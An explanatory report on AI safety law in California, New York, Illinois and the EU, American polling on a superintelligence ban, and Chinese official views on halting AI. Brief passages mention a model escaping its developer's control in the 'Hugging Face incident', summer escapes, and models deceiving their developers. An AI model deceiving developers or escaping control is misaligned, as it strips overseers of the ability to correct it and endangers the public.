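OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. In August 2024, Wiener dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury in response to industry advice, according to Bustamante, who followed the bill for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

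Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

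The first complaint is an odd reason to reject the whole bill, because if small models are also dangerous, the obvious remedy is to cover them too. Newsom also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state's Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have put California's position as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk" (CalChamber (2024)).

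### What SB 53 kept

A year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it focuses on large companies even more than SB 1047 did. He signed it although experts he had appointed after the veto had warned against thresholds based on developer size, so his objection to regulating by size can't have been decisive. The more important difference is that SB 53 lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing a dangerous model.

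Wiener also weakened the bill on its way through the legislature to satisfy opponents. The changes included dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 53* (2025). The committee called the result "a very light-touch approach".

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its capability thresholds and safeguards, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

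California's law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so if a company has promised to stop at some threshold, the state can fine it for carrying on. For example, OpenAI's promise to halt at its "critical" threshold has some legal force if it is part of the framework OpenAI publishes under the act. However, the law doesn't require a framework to contain a halt clause.

The obligation is weak because a company can delete its halt clause at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have rewritten its pausing rule in February 2026 under these terms. The penalty of $1 million per violation is also very little to a frontier developer, at 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it.

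A company can also dispute what its framework requires. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No penalty appears to have followed. Vaguer frameworks will make it harder for the state to prove a violation.

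The duty to report incidents is narrow and may not have covered the Hugging Face incident, the event that did most to change companies' behaviour in 2026. Loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody. It might still have qualified under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers, but that clause excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

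### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

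Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions of the RAISE Act. The later version drops the prohibition and lowers the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also lacks the earlier version's audits and special protection for whistleblowers. Cooley attributes the removal of those two provisions to the 2026 amendments, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says lawmakers had already removed both. Most of the new text came from California's SB 53.

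The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state cannot refuse one because a model is dangerous. A company that never files can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. More important in practice, a new office in the Department of Financial Services may write further reporting rules without new legislation.

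Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. In the version the Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result.

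The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, and explains any material deviation. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. This improves on the Seoul commitments, which didn't require anyone to check compliance. But the auditor doesn't assess whether a model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

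| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| What they publish | Framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours |
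| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market. Companies are unlikely to write a separate framework for each state, so these rules could become a national minimum unless Congress or the courts override them.

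### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, before any of the three state laws, and its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause all work on models at the same level. Under the EU Act, a provider (the Act's term for the developer) whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking account of its capabilities and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models.

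Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model from theft and tampering. The article doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills some of this gap. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it is meeting its duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

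For each danger, a signatory divides risk into tiers, which must be measurable and defined by what the model can do. At least one must be a tier that its model has not yet reached. The signatory then explains which tiers are acceptable and why, and leaves a safety margin for errors in testing. Karnofsky's weapons threshold could serve as one of these tiers.

Under the if-then rule in Measure 4.2, a signatory that finds the risks unacceptable, or soon to be, must fix the problem before it continues developing, selling or using the model. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. The company still judges its own risks, as under the Seoul commitments, but the Commission's AI Office receives its framework and a report on each model, and can question its reasoning. The Code also generally requires independent outside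 evaluators. Deadlines for first reports of serious incidents range from two days for disruption of a power grid or similar infrastructure to fifteen days for less urgent harm.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts, particularly those on copyright, would harm innovation. Its choice suggests that a self-administered halt was among the less objectionable parts of the Code.

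Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In its first four months with these powers, the Commission does not appear to have used them to fine any developer or order a frontier model off the market.

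### Who can order a stop?

| Law | Can a public authority stop a model? | On what evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, a court at the attorney general's request | Failure to take reasonable care |
| SB 53 | No; fines only | A broken framework, a missing report or a false statement |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | It made risky deployment illegal, with fines of up to $30 million | Unreasonable risk of critical harm |
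| RAISE Act, as amended | No; fines only | As in SB 53, or a missing disclosure statement |
| SB 315 | No; fines only | As in SB 53, or a missing audit or disclosure statement |
| EU AI Act | Yes, the European Commission | The Commission finds a stop "necessary and appropriate" |
| EU Code of Practice | No; the company stops itself | The company's own finding that the risk is unacceptable |

The three state acts don't provide for an injunction, but a state's attorney general might still seek one under another law, such as a law against dangerous products.

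Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may fine a provider that refuses. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it independently, through paid experts if necessary, rather than rely on the company's own tests. The Commission can act without proof that the model has already hurt anyone.

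But this power covers only the European market. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission could keep a model from European customers while its developer went on training it in California. Recursive self-improvement, the danger that most worries supporters of a ban, happens inside a company and can involve models that are never sold. The strongest power to stop a model in force in these four jurisdictions is therefore poorly suited to preventing it. Measure 4.2 does cover development, but it applies only to signatories and relies on their own judgement.

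Article 5 of the Act also bans uses of AI such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation, but none of its bans concerns superintelligence. The state laws do not ban any kind of AI system.

### Why disclosure passed and halts did not

Legislators were more willing to accept strict rules than the enacted laws suggest. California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9 and gave final approval to SB 53 by almost the same margin, 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). New York's legislature also passed a ban on risky deployment. In both states, the governor objected. Some legislators may have voted for the stricter bills because they expected the governor to block or soften them, but the votes are still evidence against the idea that no elected body would accept a halt.

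Governors had more reason to worry about driving companies away. A state that alone stopped its developers would lose jobs and tax revenue, while developers elsewhere could continue and pose much the same danger to its residents. Publishing a framework is a small burden, so a disclosure law gives companies no reason to leave.

The leading developers also dropped most of their opposition once the halt was gone. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, welcomed New York's law when Hochul signed it and backed SB 315, according to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Particle News reports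 that Anthropic also supported SB 315. With both companies in favour, the bill passed the Illinois House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to NBC News figures in anintent (2026).

Trade groups continued to object even to disclosure requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, and complained of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They also said the bill should cover dangerous models from small companies, a criticism similar to Newsom's of SB 1047. These groups represent many companies besides frontier developers, so their position may differ from that of the largest labs. Some labs may also have been content to let a trade group oppose a bill that they preferred to praise or ignore.

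Disclosure rules also don't require officials to decide the hardest question, which is whether a model poses an unreasonable risk. Answering it takes evidence that hardly anyone outside the company had in 2024, whereas an official can easily tell whether a company has published a report within 15 days. Newsom asked for evidence before regulation, and his panel recommended transparency partly as a way to get it. Gathering evidence first is reasonable if the danger grows slowly enough for governments to learn from the reports.

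The EU seems to have accepted a power to stop AI models mainly because its product law already lets authorities recall dangerous toys and machinery, and the AI Act extends that approach to models. The EU also has fewer frontier developers to lose. During negotiations over the Act's rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and wanted codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI company, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively.

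California will start publishing yearly summaries of the incident reports it receives in 2027. If the summaries describe serious near misses, they could supply the evidence that Newsom found lacking in 2024. But they may contain very little, because in most of the incidents that companies must report, somebody has already been hurt.

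## Does public opinion make a ban more feasible?

Most Americans tell pollsters that companies should not build superintelligence, at least until someone can show that it is safe. Far fewer choose to stop AI development when slowing it down is also an option. In the November 2026 midterm elections, prices mattered more to voters than AI, and the clearest votes on AI were about where companies may build data centres.

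### What the polls measure

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) appeared days before the Statement on Superintelligence and supplied its best-known figures. In this poll, 64% of American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported what the institute called the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

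The 64% combines two groups. As Transformer noted, 30% said "never" and 34% said only after confirmation that people can control the technology and make it safe. The second group roughly shares the Statement's position, while the first wants something stricter.

The 5% figure is easier to misread. Hardin reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the 5% are only the people who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". About 11% more would have left it to normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well as "as quickly as possible" does. The pollster classed another 16% as ambiguous.

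According to Bryson Gillette's full report on its poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of superhuman AI and rated lists of its benefits and risks. The poll therefore shows what people think after a short briefing, which may differ from what they thought before it. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain their opposition. Among those who knew most about what current AI can do, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. However, people who worked on AI were unusually likely to support unrestricted development.

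In separate questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at least 37% supported both. These respondents may have wanted a pause first and regulated development afterwards, but their answers don't show which policy they would choose if they had to pick one.

Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again in late September 2026, and 58% of voters opposed companies building it (Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The question and the sample had both changed, so the result is not good evidence that opposition fell.

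### Stop, or slow down?

Polls without a campaigning sponsor also find majorities for a pause. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of respondents were in favour and 16% were opposed. The question began "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause" and described a pause that would last "until stronger regulations are in place". This wording probably increased support by giving the idea authority and implying that the pause would end.

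Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS poll from that month in which more people also preferred slowing down to stopping. In October, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast" (Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), but they could have supported either slowing down or stopping.

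Safety rules are more popular still. Quinnipiac found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release. The 86% is not directly comparable to the 30%, because people judged the standards alone but had to choose the stop over three alternatives. But the standards still lead a pause by about 20 points when people judged each alone. The public thus seems to lean towards conditional rules, though none of these questions covered whether a company that fails a test should have to halt.

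Small changes in wording also affect poll results. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause on some AI research, while YouGov's polls had found around 60%. Rethink Priorities suggested that its own "somewhat more neutral framing" might explain the gap. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a poll that came out a week after the sponsors announced their bill. Few voters can have known the bill's contents by then, so most were probably judging the pollster's summary.

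### Does mentioning China change the answer?

Most voters favor caution on AI even when a pollster mentions China. In December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*). However, "careful" is an attractive word, and voters could choose it without accepting that China might win.

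An older poll offered voters a harder choice. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found that 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements. Another 23% wanted the United States to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China, Time reported. Support for the first option is not quite support for a treaty, since the United States could try to impose such restrictions without negotiating. Neither poll asked whether voters would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require.

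| Proposal | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No superhuman AI until safe, or ever (Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute) | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | 64% in favour |
| Companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered US voters, September 2026 | 58% opposed |
| Temporary pause until stronger regulation (Verasight) | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | 67% in favour |
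| Stop until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options (Quinnipiac University Poll) | US adults, September 2026 | 30% chose it |
| Independent safety standards, even if slower (Quinnipiac University Poll) | US adults, September 2026 | 86% in favour |
| Use the US lead to stop every country (Time) | US voters, June 2024 | 50% chose it |

British opinion looks similar. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025, 60% of adults supported outlawing AI smarter than humans, and 87% supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release.

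Comparable evidence from China is scarce. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of Dutch people. Ipsos's online sample in China is richer and more urban than the population as a whole, and the question was about everyday products, which people can like while still fearing superintelligence. But the survey gives no sign of public pressure on Beijing to stop developing it.

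### How much did voters care?

Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't change anyone's vote. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Gallup found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports another survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

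Data centres were the exception. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and big majorities opposed having one in their own community (CBS News, 2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*). In a Wall Street Journal poll, 56% of voters called data centres a key issue in their choice for Congress (cited in *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, In These Times).

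The article's two writers work with Make the Road Action, a campaign group that canvassed in several of these areas. In north-eastern Pennsylvania, more than 77% of the voters it surveyed were worried about data centres, especially their effect on electricity bills. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills isn't voting against superintelligence, and might welcome the same data centre in another county. But frontier developers need data centres, so enough local refusals could slow AI development even if people don't agree about its dangers.

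### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

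Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, more than a quarter of it on one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the industry did not gain an ally from its most expensive victory, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

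After that, the networks shifted their spending to safer races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest amount in those races was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the crypto and AI industries' money in competitive races had supported losers, though more than two-thirds of the $250 million she counted came from crypto.

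Party probably mattered much more than AI in the 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, including those on the pro-regulation side. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in key races, but frustration with the president is a simpler explanation for most of the result. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes voters as exhausted and exasperated by him.

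The elections should nevertheless make it easier to pass AI rules of some kind. White argues that the crypto committees' power rested largely on lawmakers' fear of them, and the AI committees modelled on them now look less frightening too. But neither network was campaigning for a ban. A lawmaker who no longer fears Leading the Future's money can support Public First's milder measures, but has no new reason to support Sanders and Casar.

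### Will the coalition hold?

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon can both oppose superintelligence partly because the issue has not yet divided the parties. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people who opposed building it under current conditions were ideologically similar to adults in general.

There are signs that concern about AI is becoming more partisan. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). Dean Ball, who criticised the Statement, had warned about negative polarisation, in which people reject a cause because their opponents support it, and Zvi thought he was right to do so. Democrats have now won an election partly by attacking data centres. If Republicans respond by defending AI, a ban will lose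 the cross-party support it would need in the Senate.

### Can concern change what is feasible?

Campaigners for a ban answer that feasibility can change. Many people may privately oppose superintelligence but say nothing because they think their view is unusual, and politicians who hear no opposition conclude that a ban is a fringe idea. Zvi thinks the Statement's main purpose was to create common knowledge, meaning that people know that others share their view and that those others know it too. A frightening event might do this much faster by making everyone watch the same danger at once.

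In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were already concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This suggests that a reader of Zvi's post was wrong to object that the public has heard too many warnings of catastrophe and will ignore this one until something terrible happens. The summer's escapes surely contributed to the public's concern, but they led to a voluntary accord and stricter bills, not a ban.

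The history of nuclear testing gives campaigners for a superintelligence ban some encouragement. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, and one of the crew later died. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against such tests, and concern about fallout spread to the United States. But the Partial Test Ban Treaty came only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers' leaders. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly easily. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those legal, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Training an AI model inside a data centre is more like an underground test, because outsiders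 cannot easily detect it and it produces no fallout to alarm them.

Public support has achieved much less when people did not see the issue as urgent. In November 1982, voters in eight of nine states approved measures calling for the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals, but neither government did so. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although polls found that about four in five Americans supported it.

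Human cloning is an even better test, because hardly anyone supported it. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within two weeks, and nineteen European countries signed a binding ban the following January. In the United States, about nine in ten people thought cloning humans was morally wrong. The House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed one. Senators agreed on banning cloned babies but disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, and some would not accept a ban that covered only babies. The same dispute defeated an attempt at a United Nations treaty.

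A superintelligence ban could easily fail in this way. Most people can agree not to build something that might escape human control, but a workable ban may also have to cover ordinary models and research, which many of those people want to keep. It would also face opponents that the cloning bans did not, because no large industry depended on cloning people and no great power feared losing a race to do it.

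The effect of a shock would depend partly on its type. If terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon, the obvious response would be to require better safeguards, which the conditional bills in Congress already offer. If a model escaped and its developer could not regain control, a ban would look much more reasonable. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that opportunities for policy change close quickly and favour people who already have a proposal ready. Campaigners for a ban have a bill and a draft treaty. Their greater difficulty is that an accident alarming enough to win support for either might also be irreversible.

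## What do the Chinese government and Chinese scientists say about halting advanced AI?

Chinese leaders say AI must stay under human control, but they do not appear to have endorsed a ban on superintelligence or named a capability at which developers must stop. Some of China's most eminent AI scientists have gone much further. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, signed the Statement on Superintelligence and helped write international proposals for conditional limits. Chinese companies have mostly promised less than their American competitors.

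### What the government has endorsed

China set out its position in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Foreign Ministry supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed "technological monopolies" and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, probably referring to American limits on chip sales.

Chinese officials have occasionally talked about stopping AI. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, whose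 staff wrote the draft treaty. MIRI wants a halt and chose quotations that suggest China would negotiate. The remarks show that senior officials will discuss catastrophic risk in public, but neither man proposed a rule for when AI development must stop.

In July 2025 the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world AI organisation. The plan, translated in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an "international public good". AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* found detailed safety proposals in it but no clear account of how to carry them out.

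On 16 July 2026, 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the organisation's founding agreement, according to *Former US Defence Official Hypes the "China AI Threat"* (Suo, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. DW names Russia, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories. The United States is not a founding member, so the organisation has little influence over most frontier developers and could not run a global halt.

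The next day, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In his speech, officially published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asked for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". He said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

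Arcesati is not sure Xi shares the worries of AI safety researchers. Chinese policy has long required AI to be "controllable" (可控), which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The term Xi used in July, 失控, more naturally describes a system that its operators can no longer control. But he also wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability", which does not suggest he wants to slow AI development.

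The most detailed official text on these dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration, China's main internet regulator, released it with help from universities, research labs and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the framework calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It also sorts AI risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious" (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

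The framework includes a scale of danger and a circuit breaker, which are two parts of an if-then rule, but it does not appear to require a system at any particular level to stop. The "kill switch" bills in the US Congress have the same gap. The framework is also not binding.

The framework could still have practical consequences. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese regulators to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than American regulators would. Four months after the framework's first version came out in 2024, the standards body published a draft plan for the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. China could adopt a domestic halt threshold in the same way, without negotiating a treaty.

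Beijing also has more power over releases than Washington does. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. Sheehan and Singer note that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content. Like the EU's power to recall models, the filing rule doesn't cover research inside a company.

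Chinese reports about "super intelligence", like American ones, need careful reading because the term may refer to AI in general. Phoenix TV's *Bessent: US to Discuss "Super Intelligence" with China at APEC* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary planned to raise 超级智能 with Chinese officials. The phrase ordinarily means superintelligence, but here it evidently translates the Trump administration's new name for AI. The secretary listed warnings about risks and standards for testing models as topics, but not a prohibition.

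### Beijing's reply to the call for a slowdown

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, Chinese officials responded mainly to what he had written about China. He had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" and had asked the US government to keep China from getting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy. President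 Trump had played down the call for a slowdown the day before, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

*Targeting China's AI* (2026), a commentary in the state-run *Global Times*, accepts that loss of control is a real problem for all of humanity but objects to the order of Amodei's steps. Under his plan, the United States would first use chip controls to widen its lead, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. The commentary adds that a slowdown without China would be pointless because China is one of the world's largest suppliers of AI.

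The complaint about the order is strong, because a halt tends to preserve the gap between the parties and China would be agreeing to stop while further behind. Amodei has the opposite worry, that China might use an American slowdown to overtake the US. Each side wants a secure position before it stops, and they cannot both have one at the other's expense. Amodei's worry is a good reason to include China in a slowdown, but it doesn't give China a reason to refuse one.

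In *Amodei Wants to Turn a Frontier Slowdown into a Cage for China's AI*, Hu Xijin (2026), a nationalist commentator and former editor of the *Global Times*, says he believes that Amodei does want to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but also wants to suppress Chinese competitors. Hu describes their models as cheap and either equal to the best American ones or three to six months behind. In his view, AI is still embedded in geopolitics and not the other way round, so Chinese readers should ask how Washington might use any slowdown.

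None of these officials or commentators rejected slowing down in principle or offered to do it. Their replies are good evidence that Beijing would refuse a slowdown that came with tighter chip controls, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to an offer on equal terms, because Amodei did not make one.

### Chip controls and trust

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which makes it harder for Beijing to believe that American proposals for a halt are about safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a policy organisation, described the problem from Beijing's side to Castillo and Chan: if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

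The suspicion extends to safety measures that American companies apply to their own models. In *Who Is the Real "Supervillain" of Global AI?* (2026), Hu Dingkun of the official *Science and Technology Daily* writes that on 12 June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, which temporarily barred all foreign users. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to partners vetted by the US government. He regards the safety argument as a cover for "America First", because the restrictions give Americans the best tools first.

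This would complicate a conditional agreement, because the usual first response when a model crosses a threshold is to withhold it from the public. If the developer and its chosen partners can keep using the model, a foreign rival sees an American company with a powerful system that nobody in China can obtain. To reassure Beijing, a halt would probably have to cover internal use too, and inspectors would need a way to check that internal use had stopped.

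Chip controls would complicate those inspections. Amodei wants a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, China would have to declare its large chip clusters, including any chips its companies had bought despite the controls. It would have little reason to declare those chips unless the United States promised not to punish the buyers.

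The two countries also disagree about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the Americans are right, a halt by the leading American companies would also slow their Chinese rivals somewhat. That should make Washington less afraid of a shared halt, but neither government has an incentive to make this argument.

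### What Chinese scientists have signed

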